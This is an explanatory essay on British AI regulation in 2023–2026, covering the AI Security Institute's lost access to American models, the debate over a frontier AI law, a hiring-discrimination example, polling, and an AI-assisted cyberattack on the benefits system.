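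Events in September 2026 showed how easily the Institute could lose access to new models. Early in the month, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a set of American organizations without giving it to the Institute, which had never before been left out of testing an Anthropic model before release, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the company had declined to submit the model, which suggested the decision was its own. Then, on 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the Institute until American agencies had tested them. An official gave the reason as "because they're American companies" and said the US wanted to secure its own systems first (Stan,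 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The request also covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched two days before Politico's report, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

The White House dropped the request in October. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days until access returned, but they start from Politico's report, and Anthropic had held back Mythos 5.1 at least two weeks before that report. American developers can again share models with Britain without defying their own government, as The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reported, but doing so is still voluntary.

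The episode is strong evidence that goodwill is fragile, but weaker evidence that a British law would solve the problem. If Parliament had required access, OpenAI and Anthropic would have faced contradictory demands from two governments, and they would probably have obeyed the United States, where they are based. A legal duty would help more in ordinary times, when a company finds testing inconvenient or wants to hide a bad result. It could also require developers to explain how they trained a model and what they did about the flaws that testers found, which they don't have to do now.

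In November 2024 Ilott and Leung, leaders of the Institute, welcomed the government's plan to put it on a statutory footing, calling this a critical step toward the "power and independence" it needed. Two years later it still had no power to compel access to unreleased models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose making the Institute less dependent on early access in the meantime. It could help British testing firms meet a recognized standard, and build on Inspect, its free software for running evaluations, which several other national institutes already use. These changes would make the Institute more useful, but they wouldn't give it access to unreleased models.

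Burnham now wants independent experts to be able to check how developers manage risk, perhaps from inside the companies. Byrne asked whether the companies would agree, since Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about its safety work. Burnham replied that people in the industry were worried too and had told him that intervention was needed. For now, his office says he is "offering" the companies independent evaluation by the Institute.

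## Light regulation, binding law and the pursuit of growth

No British law obliges the companies to accept an evaluation, so Burnham can only offer them one. Sunak's government chose that course in a March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, before it announced the Bletchley summit. Labour promised in 2024 to bind the largest developers by law but had not done so by December 2026.

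### The white paper of March 2023

The white paper created no AI regulator and no new legal duties. Under it, existing regulators would apply five principles in the fields they already covered. AI systems should be safe, secure and reliable, and people should be able to find out when an organization uses them and how they reach decisions. The systems should treat people fairly, someone should be accountable for them, and anyone harmed by an AI decision should be able to challenge it and get a remedy. The medicines regulator would apply the principles to a diagnostic tool, for example, and the Financial Conduct Authority to a bank's credit scoring. The idea was to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself, because drafting a poem carries very different risks from helping decide who gets a loan.

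Ministers said they were avoiding a new law because heavy legal requirements would hold back innovation and Parliament could not rewrite them as fast as the technology changed. They wanted to avoid "unnecessary blanket rules", a phrase quoted in *AI Governance*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin. The principles had no legal force. The government expected to require regulators by law to take account of them after a trial period, but it never did. In February 2024 it accepted that every country would eventually need legislation, once people understood the risks better.

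Not all critics wanted more rules. That same month, a House of Lords committee complained that policy had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety. It wanted more effort on opportunities and near-term risks, and warned that large developers might capture the regulators, according to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024). In May 2024, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee judged that regulating by sector was right in *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*.

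### Screening job applicants

Suppose a British retailer uses an AI tool to rank job applicants. A British software company sells the tool, which it built on an American developer's general-purpose model. The tool marks people down for gaps in their employment. More women than men take time out to look after children, so it rejects more women.

The retailer is exposed to a claim of indirect discrimination under the Equality Act 2010. This occurs when an employer applies the same rule to everyone, the rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, and the employer cannot show that the rule is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. A rejected applicant can go to an employment tribunal, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission can investigate. Blaming the software is not a defence, because the retailer chose to use it.

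The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, could act too. The retailer must handle applicants' data fairly and explain what it does with them. Applicants whom the tool rejects without meaningful human involvement can contest the decision and ask for a person to review it. The regulator can order changes and impose fines of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Automation bias weakens this protection, because a recruiter who approves nearly everything the tool suggests looks, on paper, much like one who checks its suggestions.

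The law is harder to apply to the American developer, which is not the applicants' prospective employer. If their applications pass through its servers, it usually handles them on a customer's instructions, so the customer bears most of the responsibility. The developer has duties over any personal data in its own training material, but those do not cover the retailer's hiring decisions. The Equality Act forbids knowingly helping someone to discriminate, but a company that sells a general-purpose model will rarely know how one retailer ranks applicants. No regulator is responsible for checking the model for bias before other companies build on it.

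The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) lists weaknesses in existing protections, including uncertain liability, the difficulty of tracing the cause of a harm and the limits of human oversight. The committee of MPs and peers wants an oversight body that covers the whole AI supply chain, according to Woollacott's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (2026). Its proposals would also require due diligence from developers as well as from the firms that use their models, according to Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (2026). This duty would close much of the gap in the retailer's case, but it would still be difficult to enforce against a company in California.

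### The argument over a law

People who oppose an early law say it would drive investment abroad and become outdated almost immediately. In May 2026 the Conservative MP Charlie Dewhirst told the Commons that some European technology leaders feared EU rules were "strangling their ability to compete". He asked ministers to rule out tying British firms to a framework that could stifle growth, according to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2026). Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, is less hostile to legislation in principle but has said he will not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", as Breese reported.

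Supporters of binding duties say that a company can drop a voluntary promise whenever it becomes inconvenient. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, makes this case. Liam Byrne chairs the committee, which has Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members. The committee points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to a new model, disclosure of an incident, or any action when the Institute and a company disagree about safety. The ten gaps it identifies include the lack of any power to halt a release and the weak controls on models that companies use internally before releasing them. It wants a legal duty on developers to prevent harm and narrower laws against known risks.

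Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer who has twice introduced an AI bill in the Lords, calls the choice between regulation and innovation "complete nonsense". He told a London conference in May 2025 that "right-size regulation" was good for citizens, innovators and investors (Hogg, 2025, *‘Complete nonsense’ to choose between AI innovation and regulation*). Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, put more weight on international standards, which would make differences between national laws matter less. He also favored sandboxes, where companies test products under a regulator's supervision. Navrina Singh, who runs an AI governance company, doubted that a general standard would achieve much if firms met it only as a formality.

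There is little evidence that an AI law would cost Britain much investment. Europe's technology sector, whose weakness many in the industry blame on EU law, was already behind America's when the first parts of the AI Act took effect in February 2025. Britain also has more obvious obstacles to growth. Its industrial electricity costs three times as much as America's, and 80% of its working data center capacity is in London, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank. A law aimed only at frontier developers would not affect most British start-ups. It might still hurt Britain if those developers responded by releasing their best models there later, and the Carnegie Endowment thinks it is already unclear on what terms Britain will get them.

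The worry that law will become outdated has better support. The European Commission drafted the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and legislators then had to add rules for general-purpose models. That is a good reason not to write detailed technical rules into an act of Parliament. It is a much weaker reason to oppose a duty to report incidents or give testers access, because such a duty does not depend on how a model works.

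The evidence on voluntary promises favors the people who want a law. In 2024, MPs found that the Institute could not get some developers' models for testing before release. They asked the next government to identify any company that had refused, in breach of its Bletchley commitment (Rowe, in *MPs on AI*). In September 2026, the Institute temporarily lost access to new American models. But Byrne's committee concedes that most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction.

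The claim that trust helps people adopt AI is plausible, and Narayan himself makes it. He told a parliamentary committee that Britain would capture the opportunity of AI "only if people adopt it with trust", according to a UK Parliament transcript. Byrne's committee, using estimates from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, says AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to the growth of British labor productivity, worth about £12 billion to £38 billion in extra output annually. These estimates don't measure how much a law would raise adoption. Liz Kendall, who became technology secretary in September 2025, wrote in *Prepare or decline* (Kendall, 2026) that business investment in AI was already helping the economy. If so, at least some firms are not waiting for a frontier law. Such a law also might not reassure someone whose main worry is a screening tool.

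### Labour's promise and what happened to it

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation on "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The plan was narrower than the EU's AI Act and would have added legal duties for frontier developers to a system that otherwise relied on existing regulators. But the King's Speech of 17 July 2024, which listed the new government's planned laws, contained no AI bill and said only that ministers would seek to establish appropriate legislation.

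Growth came first. On 13 January 2025 Starmer launched the AI Opportunities Action Plan, written by Matt Clifford, who had been Sunak's negotiator at Bletchley. It made 50 recommendations, mostly about computing power, data, skills and the use of AI in public services. The government would create "AI Growth Zones", where data centers could get planning permission and electricity faster, and increase public computing capacity for research twentyfold by 2030. Starmer wanted AI "mainlined into the veins" of the nation. An audit a year later found that the government had delivered three-quarters of the proposals. But in July 2026 the Carnegie Endowment described the promise of thousands of jobs and billions in investment for the northeast of England as unfulfilled.

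Perrigo (2025), in *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does*, attributed the bill's repeated delays to the struggle to restore economic growth. By June 2025 ministers had put it off for at least a year and were planning a wider bill that would also cover copyright. When Narayan became a junior minister that September, Transformer's *Britain’s new AI minister actually ‘gets’ AI* still called the bill "forthcoming". In June 2026 a member of the Lords asked why the government was legislating on cybersecurity but hesitating over AI safety. The peer's explanation was that Britain feared impeding growth and cited Europe as a warning (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

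TIME reported a YouGov poll on the subject, commissioned by Control AI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). YouGov questioned 2,344 British adults on 16 and 17 January 2025, just after Starmer launched the growth plan.

| Proposal or view | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Require developers to prove a system safe before release | 87% |
| Prohibit AI systems that can escape their environments | 75% |
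| Put the Institute into law, with a regulator's powers | 74% |
| Prohibit AI that can make itself smarter or more powerful | 63% |
| Outlaw the development of "smarter-than-human" AI | 60% |
| Trust technology chief executives to act in the public interest on AI regulation | 9% |

Perrigo's article paraphrases the questions instead of quoting them. The exact wording matters because the sponsor had a clear interest in the answers and a small change in phrasing can move a result by many points. Even so, 87% is too large a majority to attribute to phrasing alone. It is harder to know what respondents thought they were supporting. Testing cannot rule out every risk, so a law requiring proof of safety might in practice ban all new frontier models. Some of the 87% presumably did not want that, since only 60% supported a ban even on "smarter-than-human" AI.

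Andrea Miotti, who runs Control AI, accused the government of sidelining its promises "for the shiny attraction of growth". He wanted "narrow, targeted, surgical" rules for the most powerful models only, not a British version of the EU's act. Labour had promised something close to this. Sixteen lawmakers from the two main parties signed a statement calling for such targeted laws.

### Burnham's government

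Burnham reorganized the government's AI work as soon as he took office. He abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and spread its responsibilities across government, which left the technology industry unsure who was in charge, according to Dods Political Intelligence's *Kanishka Narayan*. Narayan, a former technology investor, became minister for AI with a seat at the cabinet table. He works in both the Cabinet Office and the new business and science department.

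Pressure for a law grew quickly. On 8 September 2026 Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill. It would ban developing, deploying or operating superintelligent systems in Britain. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, had asked Burnham to support it. The government called the bill the wrong approach. Sobel had introduced it under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short case for a new law. Such bills rarely pass without government support. Its second reading was set for 13 November.

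Narayan's own position has been unclear. On 23 September he wrote to Byrne that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan (2026)). At Labour's conference a few days later he said that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, because the country lacked the energy and data centers to build it and copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, replied that Narayan was "overstating the position", as Breese reported. A developer who trains a model on unlicensed material in Britain risks being sued by the copyright owners, but this risk does not amount to a ban on developing the model. The copyright argument is also weaker for models trained elsewhere. The picture agency Getty Images dropped the training claim in its lawsuit against the AI company Stability AI because it accepted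 that there was no evidence the training had taken place in Britain.

At about the same time, Narayan was urging countries to "harden and build defenses" against AI risks (Ahmed, 2026, *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*). On 1 October he complained that there was too much "doomerism" about AI in Westminster and said the government had to find a middle way between that and "boomerism", according to Politics Home's *There Is Too Much Westminster "Doomerism" About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026). These remarks are compatible, because Narayan seems to think Britain should defend itself against dangerous AI and to doubt that Parliament can prevent it.

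He gave the fullest explanation on 12 October at Imperial College London. "We will legislate wherever necessary," he said, but he argued that laws achieve little unless the state has the expertise to enforce them (Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). His example was the factory inspectorate of 1833, which began with four inspectors after earlier laws on child labor had failed. The example is a good one, but it supports his critics at least as well, because the Factory Act of 1833 gave those inspectors the power to enter mills and enforce the rules, and the Institute has no such power.

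In October the Council for Science and Technology, which advises the government, urged ministers to draw up an AI sovereignty plan, warning that Britain otherwise risked becoming a "high-value AI customer" (Daws, 2026, *Council for Science and Technology urges UK AI sovereignty plan*). Such dependence complicates the usual argument over safety and growth, because a country that buys its most important AI from abroad has less influence over how safe it is and less to gain from the profits.

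### The attack on the benefits system

On 26 November the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state pensions and most working-age benefits, took its online services down after a cyberattack, but payments continued. Four days later Burnham told the Commons Liaison Committee, the panel of senior MPs that questions prime ministers, that the speed and nature of the attack indicated the use of AI tools. Later in the same answer he said he was "confirming" it. As Martin (2026) noted in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*, Downing Street's written statement said only that the evidence "suggested" it. The government has not said whether AI helped human hackers or carried out the attack itself.

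The attack fits a wider pattern. Burnham said the National Cyber Security Centre had recorded more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined (Constantin, 2026, *UK PM Andy Burnham says AI tools enabled the DWP benefits hack*). The center has stressed, however, that these attacks did not exploit new kinds of weakness. Better basic defenses would therefore help whichever model the attackers used, but a British law on frontier developers might not have applied to that model.

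At the hearing, Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and called for international agreement on human control, transparency, independent checks and preventing misuse (Self (2026), in *Burnham*). He wants G20 leaders to adopt these "guardrails" in a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. The Institute is to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and Burnham will chair a new cabinet committee on AI.

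The Prime Minister's Office did not mention an AI bill when it announced all this. It promised the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which tightens the rules for services such as health, energy and water, extends them to data centers, and requires organizations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The rules do not yet cover government services like the one that had just been attacked, but ministers will add an amendment committing the government to review whether they should.
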